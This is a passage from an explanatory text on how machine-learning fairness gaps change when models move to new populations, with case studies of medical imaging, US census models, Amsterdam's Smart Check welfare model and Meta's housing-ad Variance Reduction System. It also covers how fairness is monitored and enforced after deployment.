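One failure clearly came from the shift. A network with ordinary training learned to recognize healthy X-rays in California, where it called sick people healthy at a rate 0.1 points lower for women than for men. In Boston, the rate was 3.2 points higher for women. It had risen for both sexes, by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men. Chance would typically move this gap by only about half a point, because Boston's test images include more than 25,000 of each sex and about 60% of them show disease.

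Other results are harder to interpret. Only one of the outside collections records race, so every finding about race depends on moving models from Boston to California. For the correlations, the researchers also pooled the outside collections. Images of patients aged 80 or over make up 22.6% of the Spanish collection but 0.9% of one Maryland collection, so comparing old and young patients in the pooled data partly means comparing hospitals.

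### Choosing a network without outside data

A developer usually has to choose a network before seeing any outside patients. Yang and colleagues compared eight rules for making this choice, over 42 combinations of outside collection, task and attribute. They considered only networks with an AUC close to the best from ordinary training. For each rule, they measured how much larger the chosen network's fairness gap on the outside data was than the smallest gap among the networks considered.

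To keep fairness gaps small in new populations, it was better to pick the network whose internal features revealed least about a patient's group than the one with the smallest gap in the original population. To measure how much the features revealed, the researchers froze each network and trained a simple classifier to guess the group from them. Among the training methods, one of the two adversarial ones had the smallest gaps in new populations on average.

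A likely reason is that networks use signs of age, sex or race as a shortcut. If a disease is more common among older patients at one hospital, a network can improve its predictions there by estimating age. The link between age and disease may be different at the next hospital, and the shortcut then causes errors that affect some groups more than others. But where sex or age does affect the risk of a disease, removing all trace of it may make predictions worse.

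The paper reports a p-value of about 10⁻⁹³, which overstates the evidence for the rule. A rank test that compares two sets of 42 results can't produce a p-value below about 10⁻²⁴. The researchers seem to have applied the test to 1,000 resamples of the same 42 results, which adds no new evidence.

In MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, Haoran Zhang, one of the study's lead authors, advises hospitals to test any outside model on their own patients, and to train their own models if they have enough data.

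### Several shifts at once

Yang and colleagues tested whether the collections differed in how common each disease was and in what the images looked like, both overall and within groups. Every type of difference was statistically significant, but with this many images, even small differences are significant.

Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, developed a more precise test. The auditor first draws a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which. In the paper's example of skin disease, age and sex influence which condition a person has, and all three influence the photographs. The auditor then compares the old and new populations in three steps:

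1. Compare the patients' ages and sexes directly.
2. Reweight the records so that age and sex match, and compare how common each condition is.
3. Reweight them so that age, sex and condition all match, and compare the photographs.

These are conditional independence tests. A difference in the second step means that the conditions have changed more than a change in the patients' ages would explain.

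The researchers trained a network on 12,024 cases from a US teledermatology service and tested it on 1,843 cases from Colombia. The largest accuracy gap between age groups grew from 1.05 to 12.86 percentage points. The researchers found differences between the two sets of cases at all three steps of their analysis: the Colombian patients were older, three of the 27 categories of skin condition were more or less common than expected from the patients' age and sex, and the photographs differed. For example, older women with one common skin growth had a median of five photographs each in Colombia and three in the US.

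Sampling noise makes the size of the Colombian gap uncertain but probably can't explain the gap itself. The Colombian cases include 128 women aged 65 or over. If the network were right about 80% of them, the margin of error would be about 7 points. The age groups in the comparison also include men, which makes them larger.

The second example used data from 17,641 patients in general intensive care units and 10,442 in cardiac units at the same Boston hospital. A network used each patient's first 24 hours of data to predict whether they would stay more than three days. The tests found that the two groups differed in age and sex, in five of the patients' other illnesses, and in their treatments. The reason for admission, which the network wasn't given, probably affects all of these.

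The researchers then applied a post-processing correction for equalized odds between age groups, using only patients from the general units. It was almost perfect there and harmful in the cardiac units:

| Gap between age groups | General units | Cardiac units |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, before correction | about 7 points | about 7 points |
| Accuracy, after correction | 0.8 points | 11.4 points |
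| Equalized odds, after correction | 0.00001 | 0.16 |

In the cardiac units, the equalized odds gap more than tripled after the correction, rising by 0.11 from 0.05. In the general units, the uncorrected network had been less accurate for patients aged 45 to 64 than for other patients, but in the cardiac units it had been more accurate for them. A correction that helps this group in the general units could therefore add to its existing advantage in the cardiac units. With over 10,000 cardiac patients, chance is unlikely to explain the increase unless one of the age groups was very small.

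### Remedies for one kind of shift

The same change in a model's decisions can have different causes, which need different remedies. Suppose the lender sees that B's approval rate has fallen from 0.28 to 0.20. The equal opportunity gap is still 0.10 if only base rates have changed, but it is 0.20 if only the mix of features has changed, as in the earlier example of covariate shift. If the lender wrongly assumes that only base rates have changed and raises B's true positive rate by 0.10, a gap of 0.10 will remain. If base rates and the mix of features have both changed, the gap may be neither 0.10 nor 0.20.

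Schrouff and colleagues point out that a fairness correction made on the original population provably carries over in only a few cases, mainly when nothing changes except the groups' shares of the population. One published remedy keeps only the features whose relationships stay the same in both places. It doesn't work if the outcomes have shifted, and in the intensive care example it would leave the network with no features. Other remedies adapt the model using labeled records from the new population, but this requires collecting those records and maintaining a separate model for each place.

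The tests are better at ruling out a remedy than at approving one. If they find changes in age, conditions and photographs, a remedy that assumes only one of them changed is unsafe. But if they find a change only in age, the other two may still have changed, because the tests compare only averages and can miss a real difference when the sample is small. The result also depends on the causal graph, which the auditor draws from judgment.

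### From one US state to another

Census data allow the same test with dozens of populations. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) trained boosted decision trees in one state to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They then chose thresholds that gave Black and white residents of that state equal rates of positive predictions, and applied the model to the 49 other states. The same thresholds often didn't give equal rates there. Both accuracy and the gap between the two groups' rates could rise or fall in a new state, with or without the adjusted thresholds.

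The 2018 data contain more than 30,000 records per state on average, so sampling noise can't explain large gaps in states where both groups are well represented. It may explain some of the variation in states with few Black residents.

Fairness was more stable over time. National models that satisfied parity in 2014 still did so in 2018, although their accuracy declined slightly. But the US economy grew throughout those years, so this is weak evidence about what would happen in a recession.

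Ding and colleagues also compared one national model with a separate model for each state. The gap is the white rate of positive predictions minus the Black rate, over the whole country:

| Model | Accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| National, no correction | 81.7% | 17.7 |
| National, corrected | 79.2% | 0.3 |
| One per state, no correction | 82.8% | 16.9 |
| One per state, corrected | 80.2% | −0.6 |

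Correcting each state separately gave higher accuracy, but only because the state models were more accurate before correction. The correction lowered accuracy by about 2.5 points whether it was done by state or nationally. A stronger reason to correct by state is that larger gaps in individual states can cancel out, leaving a national gap of 0.3.

In a newer experiment, Taturyan and colleagues also started with California, and tested models on 11 states with different shares of white residents. They measured each model's overall rate of positive predictions, which shouldn't depend on a state's racial mix if parity holds and nothing else changes. With both the reductions method and a post-processing method, the rate fell as the share of white residents rose, and dropped below its target. Their own mixture of reweighted models stayed closest to the target in all 11 states, but its rate varied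 too. Since all the methods had the same strict fairness limit in California, the drift probably also reflects differences between the states other than racial mix.

*Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) trained models on data from 20,000 Californians to predict who has public health insurance, and tested them on 5,000 people from each of eight states, including California. Over 100 runs, three existing fairness methods gave almost the same results as an ordinary classifier in every state. Coverage rates in the data were already similar across racial groups, so these methods may have had little to correct. The paper's own method had the best F1 score, which combines precision and the true positive rate, in five states. It did poorly in Florida, Georgia and Texas, whose populations were very different from those of the other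 five.

None of these state experiments used neural networks. But a network's decisions also depend on a local mix of features and outcomes, and the medical results show that networks have the same problem.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's experience is unusual because the city corrected a model, measured its fairness, and then measured it again on live cases. The model, Smart Check, picked out welfare applications for investigation. It was an explainable boosting machine, not a neural network. It added up the separate effects of a few features, so people could see how each one affected the score. The city measured the gaps between groups but had no formal certificate of the model's fairness.

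Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, obtained the model's code and persuaded the city to run tests on its confidential data. Smart Check used 15 features, including a person's assets and past benefits but not sex, nationality or age. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

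Being flagged could lead to requests for bank statements or a home visit, so the city wanted to spread wrongful investigations evenly. It chose to equalize the share of *all* applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. This differs from the false positive rate, which counts only applicants who don't need investigating. These are the figures for the original model:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
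|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the city's measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants. By the last measure, Dutch applicants did worse.

In a "pre-pilot", the city ran the original model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and staff rechecked those it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

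The city responded by reweighting the training data. Among cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one, and it did the opposite among the other cases. On the pre-pilot data, this nearly closed the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities. The city didn't try to correct the gap between men and women, which remained. The reweighting also made the model less fair to full-time parents.

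The city states on the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* page that the model treated groups more equally than caseworkers did on almost all sensitive characteristics. It based this claim on tests run before the pilot.

In 2023 the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 new applications. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also flagged more people than caseworkers had, although the city had built it to flag fewer, and it was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation.

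### Why the bias reversed

The model flagged too many people because its training data came from people whom caseworkers had already found suspicious, who didn't represent ordinary applicants. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people on welfare, so the model's scores were too high for that wider population. Lighthouse Reports notes that a higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags.

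The drop in base rates doesn't explain why the bias changed direction. The table implies that 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants didn't need investigating. Suppose reweighting made the model wrongly flag 14% of all applicants in each group. The false positive rates would then be 0.14 / 0.53 = 0.26 for Dutch applicants and 0.14 / 0.40 = 0.35 for non-Dutch applicants. If base rates fell to the same level in both groups and these error rates stayed the same, the model would again wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often. The pilot found the opposite, so either something else changed or chance played a part.

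Reweighting isn't a sufficient explanation either, because the reweighted model had already passed the nationality test on the pre-pilot data. Reweighting may have overcorrected for the new applicants, but only if they differed from the old ones. It explains the reversal between men and women even less well, because the gap that disadvantaged men was still there after reweighting.

Subjective labels may have contributed. The city admitted that whether an application deserved investigation was open to interpretation. If pilot staff judged flagged applications by a different standard from pre-pilot staff, the measured bias could change even with the same model and similar applicants. To separate this from a real change in the applicants, the city could have had the same staff judge a mixed set of old and new applications.

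The gap could also be sampling noise. Suppose the pilot had 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 14% of the men and 17.1% of the women. The relative difference is 22%, but the 95% interval for the absolute difference runs from −0.5 to 6.6 percentage points, so it could be due to chance. For a 22% difference to be statistically significant in a sample this size, the model would have to wrongly flag more than about 18% of men, which is possible given how many people it flagged. But Lighthouse Reports examined eight overlapping ways of dividing applicants, by age and parenthood among others, which makes it more likely that at least one gap appeared by chance.

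The model therefore flagged too many applicants because its training data didn't match ordinary applicants. The reversals by nationality and sex could have come from a change in the applicants, a change in how staff judged them, or noise, and these results aren't enough to tell which.

With the same assumed rates, the city would have needed about 4,300 applications for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between men and women. Pulitzer Center reports that the project's manager wanted about 12 more months of testing, which would have provided enough applications at the pilot's pace. Instead, the city ended the project in November 2023 and went back to screening by caseworkers, who were also more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, according to the city's own analysis.

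## Checking and correcting fairness after deployment

Amsterdam's staff kept checking the model's decisions on live applications, and so found that its bias had changed direction. Every certificate needs similar follow-up, because it covers one fixed model and a stated set of populations, and the applicants can drift out of that set even if the model doesn't change.

### What a lender can measure, and when

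Some fairness gaps are visible at once, while others depend on outcomes that arrive years later or not at all:

| Gap | What the lender needs | When it can measure the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Decisions and groups | The same day |
| Precision | Outcomes of approved applicants | When the loans end |
| Equal opportunity, equalized odds | Outcomes of all applicants | Never, for those it refused |

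Delay can bias the figures too. A borrower with a two-year loan may default in month three, but the lender can't be sure of full repayment until month 24, so after six months most loans with a known outcome are defaults. The lender can avoid this bias by waiting until every loan from a given month has ended, or by comparing loans of the same age.

Waiting never reveals whether refused applicants would have repaid, so the lender has to approve a few of them at random. The loan model rejects 1,440 people in group B, 180 of whom would repay. If the lender approves a random 5% of them, or 72 people, about 9 will repay and 63 will default. Each of the 72 represents 20 rejected people, so the lender estimates that it misses 9 × 20 = 180 repayers, which gives the correct true positive rate of 420 / 600 = 0.70. But by chance the number who repay could easily be 4 or 14, and the estimate would then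 be 0.84 or 0.60. The lender can reduce the number of bad loans by approving more people just below the threshold and fewer with very low scores, as long as every rejected applicant has some chance of approval and the lender weights each result by one divided by that chance.

### Tests that allow constant checking

A lender that checks its fairness gap every month has many chances to raise a false alarm. Suppose it computes an ordinary 95% confidence interval each month from all its records so far. The chance that at least one interval misses the true gap is 5% after one month, about 19% after ten and 25% after twenty, and it approaches 100% as the checks continue.

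*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023) uses tests that stay valid however often the auditor looks. In a version for a tolerance ε, the auditor starts with an imaginary $1 and bets against the claim that A's approval rate exceeds B's by at most ε. Applicants come in pairs, one from each group. Let d be 1 if the lender approves only the person from A, −1 if it approves only the person from B, and 0 if both get the same decision. After each pair, the auditor multiplies the money by

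1 + β (d − ε),

where β sets the size of the bet. On average, d equals the difference in approval rates, so if the claim is true, the auditor can't expect to make money. A theorem called Ville's inequality then says that the chance of *ever* reaching $20 is at most one in 20. The auditor can check after every pair and raise the alarm at $20.

With a tolerance of 0.05 and a β of 0.3, the auditor needs about 100 pairs to detect a gap of 0.22. If the gap is 0.08, bets of that size would lose money, and even with a better β of 0.06, the auditor needs about 3,300 pairs. Since a fifth of applicants come from B, collecting that many pairs takes about 16,500 applications. The auditor can learn a good β from earlier pairs but has to fix it before seeing the next one.

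A long period of fairness makes this test slow to detect a change. If the gap is 0.03 for the first 2,000 pairs, betting with a β of 0.06 typically shrinks the money to about 1.5 cents. If the gap then rises to 0.08, the auditor would need about 7,900 more pairs, compared with 3,300 for a test starting with $1. Starting a new $1 test every month solves this problem, but each new test has its own 5% chance of a false alarm.

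### Overruling the model as it runs

Runtime enforcement changes decisions before they take effect. The online fairness layer described earlier adjusts scores this way, but it limits only the long-run average gap between groups. *Fairness Shields* (2025) limits the gap over a fixed number of decisions. A shield treats the model as a black box, counts the applicants and approvals in each group, and changes the model's decisions when needed to stay within the limit. The designer assigns a penalty to each change, and the shield is designed to keep the expected total penalty low.

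Suppose the approval rates of groups A and B may differ by at most 0.05 over 100 decisions, and the model would approve 40 of 80 people in A (0.50) and 6 of 20 in B (0.30). Approving three more people in B would meet the limit, since 9 / 20 is 0.45. Reversing approvals in A instead would take 12 changes.

The next applicant isn't known in advance, so the shield has to plan ahead. Suppose that after 99 decisions the lender has approved 40 of 80 people in A and 8 of 19 in B. If the last applicant is from B, approval gives a gap of 0.05 and rejection gives 0.10, so the shield must approve, whatever the person's score. If the last applicant is from A, neither decision brings the gap within the limit. A shield avoids situations where the limit can't be met by working backwards from the last decision. For every possible set of counts, it finds the choice with the smallest penalty that still leaves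 a way to meet the limit.

This limit applies to the decisions themselves, so it needs no statistical margin and no assumption that the population stays the same, but an applicant's chances can depend on who applied earlier. Using a shield to enforce equal opportunity would also require knowing, at the time of each decision, who would repay.

*Fairness Shields* includes three other shields, which renew the limit at regular intervals. As in the example of the two bank branches, a small gap within every interval doesn't guarantee a small gap over all the intervals combined.

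### How Meta adjusts its housing ads

Meta built the Variance Reduction System (VRS), which corrects the delivery of ads while they run. In June 2022 the US government sued the company, alleging that its algorithms used race, sex and other protected characteristics in deciding who saw housing ads. Meta denied wrongdoing and settled the same day. The US Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) required Meta to pay a civil penalty of $115,054 and to develop the VRS.

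An advertiser chooses who is eligible to see an ad, and an auction between ads then determines who actually sees it. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula for an ad's value in the auction:

bid × estimated chance that the user responds + quality score.

An ad that appeals more to women can reach mostly women, even if the advertiser wanted to reach everyone. Once an ad starts running, VRS measures who has seen it and adjusts the bid for further users. A machine-learning module uses the latest measurement and a numerical summary of the user to decide whether to raise or lower the bid, but it does not receive the user's sex or race.

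VRS tries to reduce a quantity that the settlement calls variance, although it isn't the variance of ordinary statistics:

variance = ½ × the sum over groups of |eligible share − delivered share|.

The delivered share is a group's share of the times Meta displayed the ad, known as impressions. The eligible share is the group's share of all the ad impressions, from any advertiser, that eligible users received in the previous 30 days. Heavy users of Facebook therefore count for more. An ad might have these figures:

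| Estimated race | Eligible share | Delivered share | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| African American | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Hispanic | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Other | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

The differences add up to 0.12, and the variance is half of that, or 6%. Meta would have to move 6% of the impressions between groups to match the eligible audience.

Variance can be low even when a small group has a large shortfall. In this example, African American users received a third fewer impressions than their eligible share, yet the ad's variance is well within a limit of 10%. A group with 10% of the eligible impressions could receive none, and the variance could still be exactly 10%.

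### The targets and the reviewer

In a letter to the court, the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) set out what share of housing ads had to stay within each variance limit. The targets rose in three steps during 2023. For ads with more than 1,000 impressions, the final targets required a variance of at most 10% by sex for 91.7% of ads and by estimated race for 81.0%.

Guidehouse, a consulting firm, checked whether Meta met them. Meta proposed the firm and pays it, and the government consented to the choice. These are the results from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) and Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), for ads with more than 1,000 impressions:

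| Variance limit | Target, August 2023 | Result, May–August 2023 | Final target | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 87.2% | 94.5% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 79.1% | 89.1% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 76.1% | 81.0% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 57.5% | 61.6% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target in both periods. Guidehouse's own calculations matched Meta's exactly, but this mainly confirms the arithmetic, because Guidehouse started from Meta's totals for each ad. It had no records of individual users from the reporting periods. To test the earlier steps, such as how Meta samples users and estimates their race, Guidehouse ran Meta's process on artificial data. It also received no information on what advertisers paid, according to Imana and colleagues, and ran no ads of its own.

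Meta calculates the eligible shares from a sample of users, which may make its ads appear to meet the limits more often than they do. In the 2023 test, 39.2% of the artificial ads met the 5% limit for race when Guidehouse used the whole eligible audience, but 43.6% met it with Meta's samples. The 4.4-point difference is larger than the 4.1 points by which Meta beat its real target at the time. However, artificial ads may not behave like real ones, and the agreement allowed sampling, so the finding didn't affect compliance. Meta later asked for samples of 6,000 users instead of 5,000.

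The results also depend on how Meta infers race from surnames and locations. Its method assigns a race to a user only if the estimated probability is at least 50%, and Guidehouse found that a different cutoff would change the share of ads that pass. The calculation also excludes some impressions, for example because a user's sex is unknown. In another report, Guidehouse noted that its figures left out some ads that advertisers had placed in more than one special category.

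### An outside test

Imana and colleagues tested VRS as ordinary advertisers. They ran the same ad twice, once declared as a housing ad, which switches VRS on, and once without that label. Meta can reject housing ads that lack the label, so they used six non-housing ads, for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. The audiences came from North Carolina's voter list and had equal numbers of Black and white people and of men and women. Each ad ran for a day on a $20 budget. With two attributes and three audiences per ad, this gave 36 pairs.

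VRS changed who saw the ads. Variance by race was above 10% in all 18 comparisons without VRS, but fell below 10% in all 18 with it, and below 5% in 15. Variance by sex was already below 5% in 15 of 18 comparisons without VRS. The researchers couldn't see Meta's eligible shares, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the VRS ads, which makes those ads look closer to the target than they may have been. But the change in delivery doesn't depend on this estimate. For the hair product, the Black share of impressions fell from 60–65% without VRS to 43–44% with it.

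For the same budget, ads with VRS reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12.0% more. The two versions of each ad ran on separate audiences, so differences in competition from other advertisers may have affected individual pairs. These differences are less likely to explain an average over 36 pairs, unless the housing label changes delivery in some way other than through VRS.

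For the hair product, Imana and colleagues also counted how many people in each group saw each ad. In four of six comparisons, both groups had fewer viewers with VRS, which is levelling down. In a fifth, one group lost many viewers and the other didn't gain a similar number. The settlement permits this because it limits only the differences between shares, not how many people see an ad.

Counting impressions instead of people creates another loophole. If men and women each made up half the eligible audience for a housing ad, Meta could show it once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman. Each sex would get half the impressions, so the variance would be zero, even though the ad had reached only one woman.

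The targets also count every ad equally, whatever its size. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of impressions. If housing ads are similar, Meta could meet the 10% target for race while exempting most impressions from the limit. Imana and colleagues don't show that Meta has done this, and Guidehouse's 2024 results are some evidence against it, since ads with more than 1,000 impressions passed slightly more often than all ads with at least 300. However, those results don't report the largest campaigns separately.

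Meta has voluntarily extended VRS to employment and credit ads. Writing for the company in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, Austin (2023) presented this as another step toward fairness. When Imana and colleagues labeled the hair product ad as employment or credit, 55–60% of impressions still went to Black users, and the variance stayed above 10%. They tested only one ad, on three audiences. Austin's post was last updated in December 2023, before Imana and colleagues' test, and doesn't cover what VRS costs advertisers or how many people their ads reach.

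### Splitting the budget

Imana and colleagues also tried a simpler method, dividing the $20 equally among four campaigns for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. They compared the total with a single $20 campaign that used VRS. In the great majority of 36 comparisons, the split campaigns reached more people in every group, at a lower cost per person. So VRS costs more because of how Meta designed it, not because balanced delivery has to cost more.

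Equal budgets don't guarantee equal impressions, because some groups cost more to reach. The settlement also bars advertisers from targeting housing ads by race or sex, so Meta would have to split the budgets itself, using inferred race. A court might then treat separate budgets much like separate loan thresholds.

### After court oversight

The settlement required Meta to run VRS until June 27, 2026, and the court kept its power to enforce the agreement until the same date. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, the docket up to November 2025 contained no extension or early termination. Unless the parties agreed to an extension after that, Meta's obligation has expired.

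It is unclear whether Meta still uses VRS. In September 2026, ConductAtlas (2026) recorded an edit to a Meta help page that still mentioned housing ads as a special category, but the edit did not concern how Meta adjusts bids. Few results are public, too. The U.S. Department of Justice's page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists five reports by the reviewer, the latest covering the period up to August 2024. An outside team could repeat the paired test for only $20 per ad.

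### When a model breaches its limit

The settlement shows how slowly a breach can lead to action. If Meta missed a target, it had to explain why and propose a remedy. The government could start a formal dispute only after Meta had missed targets for two periods in a row, a total of eight months, and then had to allow at least 60 days for talks before going to court.

A lender can decide in advance what it will do and how quickly. Its options need different data:

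| Response | Fresh data needed |
|---|---|
| New thresholds for demographic parity | Recent scores and groups |
| New thresholds for equal opportunity | Recent outcomes, including some for people the model would reject |
| Retraining | Many recent outcomes, across the whole range of applicants |
| Suspension | None, but the lender should measure the gaps of whatever replaces the model |

Changing the thresholds is the fastest way to restore demographic parity, because the lender doesn't have to wait to see who repays. But it doesn't make the scores more accurate. If a recession has changed which applicants repay, the lender may close the gap in approval rates and still approve the wrong people in both groups.

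Retraining can fix the scores, but the lender's recent records contain outcomes mainly for people the old model approved. A network trained on those records alone has to extrapolate to everyone else. The random approvals that make equal opportunity measurable also help here, but a few dozen are far too few to train a network.

A repaired model also needs a new certificate, based on records collected after the change and not used for the repair. Even with the normal approximation, the earlier parity certificate required about 4,800 people in each group, so the lender would have to wait for about 24,000 applications unless it sampled group B more heavily. Meanwhile, it can limit the parity gap with a shield or suspend the model. Suspending the model isn't automatically fairer. When Amsterdam ended its project, for example, it went back to caseworkers, whose decisions also had gaps between groups.

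### How a correction changes who applies

People respond to a lender's decisions, so a correction can change the population it was designed for. Suppose new thresholds give both groups an approval rate of 45.6%, which means 912 loans for the 2,000 applicants in B. Another 500 people from B, who previously thought they had no chance, hear about the change and apply, and the model approves 100 of them. B now has 1,012 loans and nobody has lost one, but its approval rate has fallen to 1,012 / 2,500, or 40.5%, and the parity gap is back above 0.05.

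The reverse can happen under the original model, which rejects 1,440 people in B. If 400 of them don't reapply the next year, B's approval rate rises from 28% to 560 / 1,600 = 35%. The gap falls from 0.22 to 0.15 even though no one is better off.

Loans also change the scores of the people who receive them. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) shows that a fairness constraint can lower the scores of the group it is meant to help. If repaying a loan raises a person's score by 0.05 and defaulting lowers it by 0.10, a loan raises the expected score only of people who have more than a two-thirds chance of repaying. In the earlier frontier example, full parity required a threshold of 0.28 for B, and the score of a borrower at that threshold would fall by 0.058 on average. If many borrowers in B default, fewer people in the group will qualify the next time and the gap will reopen. Lowering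 the threshold again would then bring in borrowers who are even less likely to repay. To notice this early, the lender has to track the number of applicants, loans and defaults in each group as well as the gap.
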